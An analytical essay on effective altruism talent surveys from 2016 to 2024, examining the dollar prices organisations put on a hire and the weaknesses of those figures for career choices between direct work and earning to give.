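# How effective altruism organisations priced a hire in donations: the talent surveys and what they show

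## The surveys, their questions and the figures

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with the money and time available. People who take up its ideas often have to choose between direct work and earning to give. Direct work means working on a problem themselves, for instance at a charity or research group. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income so that other people can do the work.

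In *Earning to give*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours illustrates the second path with Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who gave away about $125,000 of his $250,000 salary. A nonprofit chief executive at the time might earn $65,000, so his donations could cover nearly two such salaries. That helps only if good chief executives can be hired at that salary. In 2022 Kaufman left Google for direct work on a system for detecting pandemics early in wastewater.

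The choice therefore depends partly on whether an organisation would rather have the person or the person's money. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who could donate, say, $30,000 a year ask an organisation they admire whether it would prefer that sum or another member of staff. Few people can ask this so bluntly, and it is hard to know early in a career what one's work will be worth. 80,000 Hours asked the organisations a general version of the question between 2016 and 2018. It asked respondents for the sum at which they would be equally content with the money or the hire, which can be called their indifference price. The answers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $10 million.

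William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit, in 2011 to research which careers do the most good and advise people accordingly. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that runs events and programmes for the movement, including the Leaders Forum, a yearly meeting of a few dozen core members. The meeting began in 2016 and has since changed its name, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Meta Coordination Forum*.

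### The first round, August 2016

In August 2016 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations about their hiring needs. Twelve of them answered a question about "how much in donations would you be willing to receive" to be equally content with or without "the last person you hired". The mean answer was $505,000 and the median $307,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). A few very high answers pulled the mean up. The response rate is unknown because 80,000 Hours did not say how many organisations it had approached.

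It drew a rule of thumb from the mean. Under this rule, someone about as skilled as the people these organisations were hiring at the margin would do better to earn to give if their donations would total more than $500,000 during the few years that the job would have lasted.

80,000 Hours added a correction in March 2017 because the question had not made clear whether the donations would come once or every year. It took four years as the average time that someone in their late twenties spends in a job, divided the original figures by four to get a lower bound, and restated the mean as $126,000 to $505,000 and the median as $77,000 to $307,000.

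Those ranges make sense as amounts per year. The top applies if respondents gave yearly figures, and the bottom if they gave a lump sum for the whole stay. But the $500,000 rule concerns a total for the whole stay. If the answers were yearly, the break-even point over four years would rise to about $2 million (4 × $505,000, a calculation that 80,000 Hours did not make), yet the rule stayed the same. For anyone using the 2016 figures to choose a career, they are uncertain by a factor of four even if the respondents' estimates were right.

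### Three years without a hire: 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours rewrote the question for its August 2017 round. It now asked respondents to think of "a typical recent Senior/Junior hire" and say "how much financial compensation would you have needed to receive today" so as not to mind that person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for three more years (80,000 Hours, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 2017). Of the 44 people asked, 38 responded (86%), most of them at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, California, and others by email.

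Specifying a single payment today, for a fixed three years, removed the problem with the 2016 question. The words "or anyone" also matter, because they mean that in this hypothetical nobody gets the missing person, not even a sister organisation where they could do nearly as much good.

The next survey took place in June 2018, again mostly at the Leaders Forum in Oakland. Of the 55 people asked, 37 replied, or about two-thirds. The question had changed again. Respondents now imagined losing someone they already had, rather than going without a hire as in 2017. They put a price on "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" over the next three years, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). However, 80,000 Hours' own summary of the 2018 results described the prices as what organisations would give up to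 have the right person three years earlier, which fits the 2017 question better.

The respondents came from many parts of the movement, including the charity evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Seven came from organisations involved in AI safety in both 2017 and 2018, if one includes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose work went well beyond AI. In 2017, 80,000 Hours counted three people from that institute, two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one from the research group AI Impacts and one from the AI company DeepMind. In 2018, five came from the same four organisations, one from OpenAI and one from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Most respondents asked for anonymity and 80,000 Hours published no individual answers, so readers cannot tell what the AI safety groups in particular thought a hire was worth.

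Only about two-thirds of the respondents answered the questions about price. These are the figures for both years as 80,000 Hours gave them in 2018:

| | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
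| Mean | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 90th percentile | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,210,000 |

"Senior" typically meant a director of operations, a director of research, or a chief executive or founder. Typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer. In 2018, nine of the 27 people who priced a senior hire named $10 million or more, and seven put a junior hire at $1 million or more.

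80,000 Hours called the answers "very similar" to those of the year before, which is fair for the means but hard to accept for the medians. The senior median tripled, from $1 million to $3 million, and the junior median rose from $250,000 to $450,000. The question and some of the respondents had changed, so these increases do not show that hires became that much more valuable within a year. When two dozen answers range from a few hundred thousand dollars to $20 million, a handful of new respondents can move the median a long way.

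### What one answer does to a mean

In the 2017 column of the table, the mean price of a junior hire is higher than the 90th percentile. So at least nine in ten respondents gave a figure below the mean, and the answers of very few people made up most of the total.

The same pattern is stronger in the senior figures. 80,000 Hours checked the 2017 answers for outliers, found one that greatly changed the results, and concluded that it was not an error. It then reported the senior mean both with the outlier ($7.6 million) and without it ($3.6 million).

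Those two means give a rough estimate of the respondent's answer. If 24 people answered, their answers add up to 24 × $7.6 million, or $182.4 million. The other 23 add up to 23 × $3.6 million, or $82.8 million. The remaining respondent therefore appears to have valued three years of a senior colleague at about $100 million, more than half the total for all 24. 80,000 Hours did not publish the answer itself, and the means are rounded, but rounding could shift the result by only two or three million dollars.

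80,000 Hours also published means weighted towards organisations with larger budgets. The weighted senior mean was $12.8 million, or $4.1 million without the outlier. The same kind of arithmetic gives the outlier about 9% of the total weight, compared with an equal share of about 4%, so the answer probably came from one of the better-funded organisations. 80,000 Hours skipped the weighting in 2018, saying it was laborious and had made little difference. That may be true of most of the survey, but on this question weighting had raised the senior mean by about two-thirds and the junior mean by half, from $1.2 million to $1.8 million.

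The 2017 report gives that year's mean values as $7.6 million for a senior hire and $1.2 million for a junior one, but the 2018 report gives them as $8.2 million and $1.3 million, without explanation. The discrepancy may not mean much, since a single extra senior answer of about $22 million would account for the senior gap. All this makes the medians the safer guide to what a typical respondent thought. The mean still matters for estimating the total value of many hires, and so it also matters whether the $100 million answer was justified.

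### A smaller sample, and what followed for careers

In 2018 80,000 Hours also wrote to 20 people who worked at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had at some point recommended, to check whether the main sample's views about causes reflected who had been invited. Thirteen people replied, from groups such as The Humane League and Compassion in World Farming, and six of them priced a hire. Their median was $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, about a tenth of the main sample's figures. Six answers are very few, but the gap is so wide that "what EA organisations would pay" looks like a poor description of the main results, which came largely from groups concerned with the long-term future or with building the movement.

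In 2017, 80,000 Hours concluded that many staff at these organisations were having much more impact than they could by earning to give, assuming that the prices were right and that the organisations were among the best places to donate. It repeated the point in 2018, but made an exception for people with outstanding earning ability and noted that some other organisation might need the money more. By then it was also telling readers to change their minds very little based on the survey answers.

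The figures still impressed people because they were high compared with what people could donate. Spread over three years, the 2018 median for a junior hire is $150,000 a year, somewhat more than Kaufman was giving from a Google salary. The median for a senior hire is $1 million a year, which hardly anyone can donate.

### What a funder should pay

In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay "to immediately add someone to the community" who could get a particular kind of job. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was by then covering up to half the budgets of some movement-building charities. Eighteen people answered the question.

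The median for someone able to do technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI was $2.5 million, with a 10th percentile of $350,000 and a 90th of $8.2 million. AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute had a median of $1.43 million and a wider spread, from $190,000 to $10 million. A senior security staffer in the US government working on AI also had a median of $2.5 million, but a mean of $11.83 million. The two roles outside AI had lower medians, at $950,000 for a policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks at Johns Hopkins and $1 million for a capable graduate with good Chinese who was about to begin a master's in public policy.

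80,000 Hours expected these prices to be higher than those for a recent hire, because the person would join the community permanently and would otherwise not have been in it. They are higher than the junior median of $450,000, but none reaches the $3 million that the median respondent wanted for going three years without a senior colleague. The comparison is loose, because fewer people answered and most of the descriptions didn't specify seniority.

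Impatience may explain part of it. In the same survey, the median respondent was indifferent between one good hire now and two equally able people two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, having someone three years sooner is worth about 64% of having them at all (1 − 1/1.41³), and the later years of a career add relatively little.

Respondents also had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it coming out of that year's grants for similar work, and others out of global health spending thirty years later. Anyone who thought the alternative use was worth less would name a higher price, even if they agreed with everyone else about the researcher's value.

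### The 2019 survey and after

CEA and 80,000 Hours compiled the next survey together for the summer 2019 Leaders Forum. They sent it to 56 people, and 33 (59%) replied. They again asked which skills organisations and the movement would need over the following five years, and at what stage the movement was failing to turn newcomers into committed members. They also again had respondents rate how far money and talent held each organisation back. Other questions covered how to divide the movement's resources between causes and what mistakes it might be making.

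The published 2019 results include no dollar price for a hire, in either the 2017 or the 2018 form. At the end of its 2018 report, 80,000 Hours had said that it expected to ask new questions the following year, or else to interview fewer people at length. In May 2019, its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* set out a possible replacement question. A genie offers either to create a job applicant who is as far ahead of the next best candidate as the last hire had seemed to be, or to give a sum of money to whichever organisations the respondent names. The respondent says how large the sum would have to be. The published 2019 results don't include that question either.

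In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at the same yearly meeting to put separate prices on three things: getting their first-choice applicant instead of their second, filling a role instead of leaving it empty, and having a person of similar potential join the movement.

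## What the price of a hire measures

The career argument that readers could draw from the surveys has three premises:

1. An organisation would need $X in donations to go without its recent hire for three years.
2. A new recruit would be worth about as much to it as that hire.
3. The recruit could donate less than $X over the same three years.

The argument's conclusion is that the recruit should take the job rather than earn to give. At the 2018 medians, the third premise holds for nearly everyone. The first depends on how well respondents judged their own staff. Even if they judged perfectly, the argument fails when a new recruit is worth much less than the colleague respondents had in mind.

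### Value-add

80,000 Hours' *Recap*, the May 2019 post with the genie question, gives a formula for what an employee adds over three years:

value-add = extra impact − salary − management time − other costs of hiring

The extra impact is the difference between what the organisation achieves with the employee and what it would achieve if it hired nobody. Management time, including time spent on hiring, is valued at whatever else the managers would have done with it. Other costs include changes to the organisation's culture. If the organisation would otherwise have hired somebody else, that person's value-add is also subtracted. This adjusts for replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the job nearly as well.

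Some of the costs are much the same whoever gets the job, so a modest difference in output can become a large difference in value-add. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with three made-up candidates, each of whom takes up a tenth of a manager's time:

| Candidate | Output per year | Management time | Value-add per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
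| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces 36% more than B but adds five times as much. The example leaves out salary. If each candidate earned $40,000, A would add $10,000 a year and B would leave the organisation $30,000 worse off.

Real candidates also differ in how much management they need, which may be almost none for an independent employee and a great deal for a poor fit. And an organisation that hires only a couple of people a year picks from the very top of its pool, where the gaps between candidates are wider. For example, if the heights of 100 people follow a normal distribution, the gap between the tallest and the second tallest is about the same as the gap between the 36th and the 50th. 80,000 Hours thought that large gaps between the best applicant and the next best were plausible, especially in senior roles, but was very uncertain about their size. Such gaps matter to a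 hiring decision only to the extent that the employer can see them in advance.

### Four prices for the same person

The answer also depends on what one compares the person with. Take candidate A, and suppose finding a new employee takes a month of senior staff time, which 80,000 Hours valued at $100,000 in a separate illustration.

Once A is in the job, the organisation has already paid for the search. Losing A for three years would cost it $150,000 (3 × $50,000). This is A's retention value, the quantity 80,000 Hours asked about in 2018.

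Before the search, the organisation has yet to spend the $100,000, so hiring A is worth only $50,000 more than leaving the post empty. The organisation also can't count on finding A. If it is equally likely to end up with B, who adds $30,000 over three years, the average hire adds $90,000 and the search has a prospective value of −$10,000. An organisation could therefore honestly demand $150,000 to part with A and still be right not to look for someone else like A.

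Now suppose the search is over and B is the runner-up. If A turns the offer down, B gets the job, so A's acceptance makes a difference of $120,000 over the three years. If B were almost as good as A, A's acceptance would make almost no difference, however valuable the post.

The largest of the four prices is for the movement gaining a person for life. It covers everything A will do in this job and later ones, compared with a world in which A never got involved. This price is relevant to someone deciding how much to spend on recruiting people to EA, but much less so to an applicant, who will probably be part of the movement with or without the job.

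### Why 80,000 Hours asked about past hires

In autumn 2018, readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, noticed that the organisations with these high prices were hiring few people and sometimes turned away candidates who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) attributed this to the difference between retention value and prospective value. Respondents had priced people they had already found, trained and come to trust. An organisation still has to do all of that with a future hire, and it may not work.

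In the *Recap*, 80,000 Hours quoted Luke Muehlhauser on Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts. He wrote that, despite a time-intensive application process, in most cases the organisation did not have a good idea of who would fit the role until about two months into an in-person trial.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who had written the survey question, defended the choice in the comments. He thought people could say fairly reliably how they felt today about a past hire. If he had asked what they had expected before hiring, they might have given their present opinion instead. He also thought the value of the next hire was hard to forecast, because nobody knows how well a future search will go. But he now thought the framing was "probably a mistake", because retention value and prospective value differ by much more than most readers realised.

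His defence is reasonable as a matter of survey design. But the answer to the easier question is most useful to someone thinking of leaving, and as Wiblin pointed out, that person can ask their colleagues.

### What managers would otherwise do

The same post described the figures as most relevant to someone with a job offer. A commenter whom Benjamin Todd addressed as Alex, and who had worked on recruitment outside EA, objected that such a person should use the lower, prospective figures. By the time of an offer, the organisation has evaluated the candidate but still has to train them and build trust, which in Alex's experience costs far more. Earning to give doesn't impose those costs, so each new explanation of why hiring is so expensive was another reason to prefer it.

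Wiblin estimated that an organisation has already incurred about half the costs of hiring by the time it makes an offer, depending on whether there was a trial. He added that hiring costs also reduce the value of donations if the donations pay for new staff. Alex agreed that the two effects would then cancel out, but thought that extra money at CEA and 80,000 Hours had mostly gone to other things. It could, for example, raise salaries or fund grants to others.

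Todd then suggested a simple model that would explain why organisations hire slowly. An organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. One more hire produces an extra $1 million, which is a good result but only a 10% improvement, and senior managers may have something even better to do. He argued that new staff could still do more good there than by earning to give, "since each generates $1m".

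Alex replied that the $1 million was the wrong number. If all the possible hires for a post decided overnight to earn to give, Alex argued, the world would not be $1 million worse off, because the managers would have time for other things. If those things were more valuable than hiring, the hire would have a negative net value. If the organisation was dividing its managers' time sensibly, one more hire would be worth about zero, and the recruit's donations could easily be worth more.

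Todd accepted that high hiring costs are a reason against working at these organisations. But he thought subtracting every opportunity cost was confusing, because every action except the best then has a value of zero or less, and a value close to zero is actually good. He preferred to rank the things senior staff could do. Hiring could rank high without ranking first, in which case recent hires would be valuable and hiring would sometimes be worthwhile, even though organisations hired few people.

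Alex answered that only one opportunity cost was at issue. If a hire produces $1 million and an internal project produces $950,000 with the same senior time, the hire comes out $50,000 ahead. But hiring also means forgoing the donations the recruit could have made, while the project does not. If those donations would exceed $50,000, the project and the donations together are worth more than the hire.

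In his last substantive reply, in the fuller copy of the thread under *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, Todd agreed that the survey figures left out the cost of finding and hiring someone, and that a prospective employee should subtract it. But he argued that a sensible respondent would already have deducted the cost of managing them afterwards. If an employee raises $1 million, but uses management time that could have raised $800,000 and draws a salary of $100,000, the organisation should ask for $100,000 to lose them, not $1 million. He roughly estimated that hiring takes one month of senior time, worth perhaps five months of a junior employee's. Over three years, that lowers the value of a junior hire by 5/36, or 14%. Alex saw little value in repeating the objection, and Todd apologised for having talked at cross purposes.

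If respondents had already subtracted ongoing management, Todd is right that subtracting it again would be a mistake. Alex doubted that they had, having often heard leaders of EA organisations quote high numbers and back down when pressed. Todd's 14% deduction lowers the 2018 junior median from $450,000 to about $388,000, but it leaves out the risk that the hire fails, which would lower the figure further. For someone who could donate $150,000 over the three years, the job is still worth more than the donations unless the chance of success is below about 47% (0.47 × $450,000 − $62,500 ≈ $150,000). This treats a failed hire as worth nothing, but a bad one can do harm, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. Even so, the difference between past and future hires probably does not overturn the career argument for this person by itself, though replaceability might.

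### The 2024 questions

80,000 Hours had not asked about the runner-up, but Rethink Priorities did in its survey at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, formerly the Leaders Forum. David Moss and Willem Sleegers published the results in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (2025).

Respondents imagined a typical hiring round. They said how much money would make them indifferent to getting their "second most preferred applicant" instead of their favourite, and how much would make them indifferent to leaving the role unfilled. They then imagined someone with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire, and said how much the EA community as a whole would need to receive, for instance through a major funder, to be equally happy without that person joining. These are the mean answers:

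| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Best applicant instead of second best | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled instead of empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Person joins the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

At both levels, the gap between the best and second-best applicants is about a third of the value of filling the post. Most of what a successful applicant appears to contribute would therefore happen without them, as long as the runner-up takes the job. A reader quoted the junior gap as $50,737 on the day the results came out, so Rethink Priorities seems to have revised it upwards since. At the lower figure, even more of a junior hire's apparent contribution would happen without them.

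In 2024, organisations valued filling a post at roughly a quarter of the 2018 mean for a junior hire and a fifth for a senior one. Rethink Priorities noted that the older figures measured the loss of an existing employee for three years, assuming that person could not work for anyone else and without adjusting for replaceability. The lower 2024 prices therefore don't show that staff had become less valuable.

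The difference that accepting a job makes also depends on what the runner-up does next. If they go on to useful work at another organisation, the successful applicant has in effect freed them to do it, and the gap between the two applicants understates that difference. If they go back to a job that does little good, nothing needs to be added to the gap. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo for the 2025 forum, urged organisations to refer strong finalists they had not hired to other organisations, so that more runners-up would find useful work.

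This also affects how to read the huge prices put on a person joining the community. In a comment on the results, Vasco Grilo divided these lifetime figures by the difference in value between the best and second-best applicants for a post. He found that a typical junior hire would have to fill 40 posts to produce that much value, which would take 121 years at three years per post. The revised junior figure reduces this to 23 posts and 69 years, still longer than a career. Moss replied that filling an empty post was a better comparison, since the median respondent put lifetime value at only about five times that. People might also become more valuable after their first job, or contribute outside their jobs.

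Grilo was not persuaded, because the usual alternative to a hire, except in a few senior roles, is a less qualified hire. Moss's comparison works if each runner-up finds another useful post, because the movement then gains a worker overall. Grilo's works better if there are too few posts for all the runners-up.

### Prices from AI safety

The forum met again in 2025, but its organisers do not appear to have published new prices for hires. Recent surveys of AI safety employers have mostly been about skills. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarised Barnes and Todd's survey of leaders in the field and gave no dollar figure for a hire. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, but called the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study".

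The blogger Scott Alexander did get a price, from an informal survey of readers with experience in AI alignment. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that 61 people responded and that he kept 50 of the answers, dropping most of the others for failing a comprehension check. Respondents valued various goods in terms of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The median respondent thought $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared their values was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each.

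This is a twentieth of the 2018 median for a technical safety researcher, $2.5 million. Much of the difference may be because the 2018 figure was for someone who could already get a job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, whereas a graduate of a training programme may not get one. Alexander recommended the numbers only as a very rough starting point.

A commenter involved in running MATS pointed out that $100,000, Alexander's rounded figure, was four to five times the cost of adding a participant. This comparison probably overstates the case for expansion because, as another commenter noted, Alexander had asked about an average graduate, and the last person admitted will usually be weaker. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours preparing, or had help from other institutions, before they arrive.

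### A donor with $50,000 a year

Someone who could get a junior job at one of these organisations might instead earn to give and donate $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over three years.

The 2018 median for keeping a junior hire was $450,000, three times the $150,000 donation, so by that figure taking the job is worth much more than donating. The job is also worth more by the 2024 mean for filling a post that would otherwise stay empty, $272,222. But if the runner-up would take the job, the relevant mean is $88,737, and donating is worth about $61,000 more.

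The $2.04 million for a person joining the community is larger than any of these, but it covers a lifetime. If this person gave $50,000 a year for 40 years, they would give almost as much, $2 million. They would still be part of the community as a donor, so the figure does not help them choose between the two paths.

The donor's decision therefore depends mainly on what happens if they say no. They can ask the employer, who may find this easier to answer than any question about indifference prices.

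The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 figure is a median and the 2024 figures are means. Rethink Priorities gave most of the 2024 medians only in charts, but it put the median value of hiring a second-choice junior applicant, rather than leaving the post empty, at $95,000. The median respondent also valued filling a junior post at about five times the difference in value between the two best applicants. Medians can't be combined exactly, but these two suggest that a typical respondent would have valued a filled junior post at around $120,000. At that value, the donor should turn down the job even if nobody else would take it.

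It is also unclear whether respondents subtracted salary. Todd thought a sensible answer would subtract it, in which case a second-choice applicant valued at $95,000 is well worth hiring. Rethink Priorities compared the same $95,000 with the cost of employing someone and concluded that it might often not be worth hiring the runner-up, which makes sense only if salary had not been subtracted. The difference in value between two applicants avoids this problem, since their salaries would be about the same.

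The respondents also differed. The 2024 forum's organisers selected attendees with a particular focus on EA's branding and on funding decisions, and the attendees' organisations were not necessarily those surveyed in 2018. Respondents in 2024 were also not told how long the hire would stay. Someone donating $50,000 a year would exceed the mean gap between best and second-best applicants after about 21 months, and the mean value of a filled post after nearly five and a half years. If respondents were thinking of a one-year stay, the fair comparison is with $50,000 in donations, and the job is worth more than that on all the 2024 means.

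## How far the answers can be believed

The first premise of the career argument is that a hire was worth the sum the respondent named. 80,000 Hours described two ways this could be false. A respondent who says $1 million might accept $300,000 instead of the hire if someone actually offered it. Or the respondent might turn down even $900,000 and be wrong to do so, because the money would have done more good than the hire.

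A real offer would expose only the first mistake. Finding the second requires working out what the person's work achieves. 80,000 Hours gave a rough example using GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. Suppose a new employee earns $100,000 a year, takes up management time worth $1 million a year and makes the recommendations 2% better. The improvement is worth $2 million a year, which leaves $2.7 million over three years after costs, close to the 2018 median for a senior hire. If the recommendations get only 1% better, the hire does $300,000 less good than they cost over the same period. The costs are illustrative, but the example shows that a price in the millions isn't absurd, and that it can depend on a single percentage point of improvement, which is very hard to judge by feel.

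### Gut feelings

Most respondents seem to have judged by feel. 80,000 Hours had the impression that they usually spent a couple of minutes on the question. It also reported that many people in the 2017 survey answered one of the trickier questions backwards, giving 1/x instead of x.

Respondents who answer in haste may guess too high or too low, but their errors tend to raise the mean when answers differ by factors of ten. If a hire is worth $1 million and half the respondents say $100,000 while the other half say $10 million, the mean is about $5 million.

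The 2024 survey had a similar problem. Attendees had 30 minutes for all of it, including questions about causes, spending and the growth of the movement. One attendee commented under Rethink Priorities' results that they and many others had found the survey very hard and that it had felt rushed. Another was especially wary of the monetary values, because she had seen little discussion of such estimates and people had only minutes to produce them.

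Some respondents in 2018 may also have read the previous year's results. Seeing a number can pull people's later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of how anchoring affects the prices people would pay or accept. The effects were strong and consistent in early studies but weaker and less consistent in later ones. If anchoring affected the 2018 answers, it pulled them towards the published figures, which for a senior hire included a median of $1 million and a mean of $7.6 million. Anyone anchored on the mean would have given a higher answer. Anchoring may therefore have helped to triple the senior median, but the changes in wording and respondents may have too. 80,000 Hours was reassured by getting similar results two years running, but the possibility of anchoring makes that similarity weaker evidence.

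Other likely errors push the price up more clearly. Managers may be too optimistic about people they chose, or may want their own work to look valuable. They can easily picture a colleague's absence, but not all the ways the organisation would adjust or everything it might do with the money. 80,000 Hours compared this with people's tendency to overestimate how unhappy a bad event will make them. Respondents may also have forgotten that losing someone frees their manager's time. Benjamin Todd thought a sensible answer would already allow for that time, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its report on the 2018 survey that it hadn't got respondents to consider the opportunity cost of employees' time or donors' money, and that this inflated the numbers.

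The question's wording may also have raised the price. SoerenMind, commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Recap*, pointed out that someone who cannot work for anyone for three years may also struggle to build skills for later. A respondent who took the question literally could have included damage to the rest of the person's career in their figure.

Other errors would make the estimates too low. Respondents may have avoided naming a huge sum because it felt uncomfortable or might discourage donors by implying that their money achieves little. They may also have overlooked how a junior employee speeds up an organisation's growth, becomes a manager or takes useful experience elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thought these effects might make up much of a junior hire's value. The figures probably also left out the trouble caused to other groups when a replacement leaves them to fill the post. These omissions could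 be large, especially for junior staff, but 80,000 Hours still thought mistakes were probably driving the estimates up.

### Losing a colleague and gaining a donation

In 2018, respondents had to say what payment would make up for losing a colleague. Economists call this willingness to accept, and it is usually much higher than willingness to pay, which is the most that someone would give up to get the same thing.

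*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that had measured both willingness to pay (WTP) for a good and willingness to accept (WTA) money to give it up. On average, people wanted 3.28 times as much to give up a good as they would pay to obtain it. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods and for people who had experience of valuing the good in real markets. A hire is not much like an ordinary private good, and managers have no market experience of setting a price for giving one up.

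Part of the gap comes from limited budgets rather than bias. A charity with a budget of $2 million can't pay $10 million to keep its research director, but it can refuse $10 million to let them go. 80,000 Hours noted that respondents would have given different answers if asked what they would pay out of their existing budgets. The gap should also be wider when what is lost is hard to replace, such as a colleague with a rare mix of skills.

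The usual psychological explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, examined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weighed about 1.96 times as much as equal gains. It is less clear that loss aversion causes the gap in prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, studied how 4,000 American adults priced lotteries with real money at stake. They found the usual gap, but little evidence that it was related to loss aversion over risky prospects.

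The gap matters for the career argument, whatever its cause. When someone chooses between a job and earning to give, the organisation gains either a person or a donation. The 2018 question compared losing a person with gaining money, which 80,000 Hours later recognised as a flaw. The right price probably lies between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Dividing the 2018 junior median of $450,000 by 3.28 gives a rough lower end of about $137,000. That is slightly less than the $150,000 someone would donate over three years at $50,000 a year, so the framing could reverse the conclusion for a fairly modest donor. The same division lowers the senior median to about $915,000, still far more than most people could give.

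The choice was also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up a colleague. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies of how hypothetical choices differ from real ones. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (Crane, 2018) reports that people said they would pay about twice what they spent under more realistic conditions. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, found that the ratio of stated to actual payments averaged 3.2.

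Those ratios are for willingness to pay, so they don't justify halving the survey answers, which concern willingness to accept. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) collected 86 results from 21 studies that had asked people what they would accept, both hypothetically and for real. Most showed no bias, or less than is typical for willingness to pay, and the belief that the bias was extreme seemed to come from a single study. In their own field experiment, Penn and Hu found no significant difference between real and hypothetical selling prices for a container of honey. That result may not carry over to colleagues, but the evidence gives little reason to lower the survey answers just because the choice was hypothetical.

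### When money is cheap

An answer can also be honest and accurate, and still say little about how much good the hire does. An indifference price depends on two things:

indifference price = good done by the hire ÷ good done by an extra dollar

If an organisation can raise money whenever it wants to expand, another donation changes little. It may sit in reserve, or pay for something another donor would have funded. So the organisation will ask for a large sum in exchange for even a moderately useful employee.

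Suppose two organisations have equally productive employees, but only one is short of money. A unit of good here is what an extra dollar achieves at the one short of money.

| | Short of money | Raises money easily |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by the hire over three years | 150,000 units | 150,000 units |
| Good done by an extra dollar | 1 unit | 0.1 units |
| Indifference price | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
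| Price if the organisation can regrant the money | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The second organisation's price is ten times higher, although its employee does no more good. If the second organisation can regrant the money to the first, each dollar does a full unit of good and the two prices are the same.

Someone who could donate $200,000 over the three years would do 200,000 units of good by giving it to the first organisation, but only 150,000 by taking a job at the second. If they judged by the $1.5 million price, they would wrongly choose the job.

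80,000 Hours thought respondents should in theory have considered passing on any money their organisation didn't need. It doubted that they had, because the question was about compensation to their own organisation. Some organisations avoid this problem with policies that limit their reserves. Where the problem did arise, the prices would be "very poor evidence" of how much donors and staff should value direct work.

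Weighting the 2017 answers by budget raised the mean prices, which fits this explanation. But the same would have happened if staff at larger organisations did more good, so the figures don't show how much of the price was due to organisations placing a low value on extra donations.

### Cross-checks

In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good organisations would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice the pool of applicants after adjusting for quality. The 18 answers, weighted by organisation size, averaged 28% for funding and 49% for applicants. The unweighted means were 36% and 48%, and the medians were 28% and 40%.

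Respondents therefore preferred applicants on every average, but by less than a factor of two, which is still compatible with very high prices. For an organisation spending $1 million a year, doubling its funding for three years costs an extra $3 million. If that produces 28% more good, 49% more would cost $5.25 million at the same rate. If the larger pool led to five extra or better hires, each would be worth about $1 million, but with ten, each would be worth half that. The survey didn't ask how many hires to expect, so the check supports the preference for applicants but doesn't confirm any particular price.

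The answers about doubling an organisation's funding aren't an independent check on the prices put on hires, because the same people gave both. Having plenty of money would lead an organisation both to report a small benefit from doubling its funding and to put a high price on its staff.

80,000 Hours put little weight on the median discount rate of 41% a year, which came from the 2018 question about having one hire now or two later. The rate fits the high prices for a three-year absence, because it implies that respondents badly wanted people soon. But the 10th and 90th percentiles were 12% and 169%, and three people would have waited only six months for the two hires, which implies a rate of 300%. A few respondents said they gave the second person little value because their organisation didn't need two people with the same skills. This misreading raises the implied rate, since someone with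 little use for a second hire won't wait long to get one.

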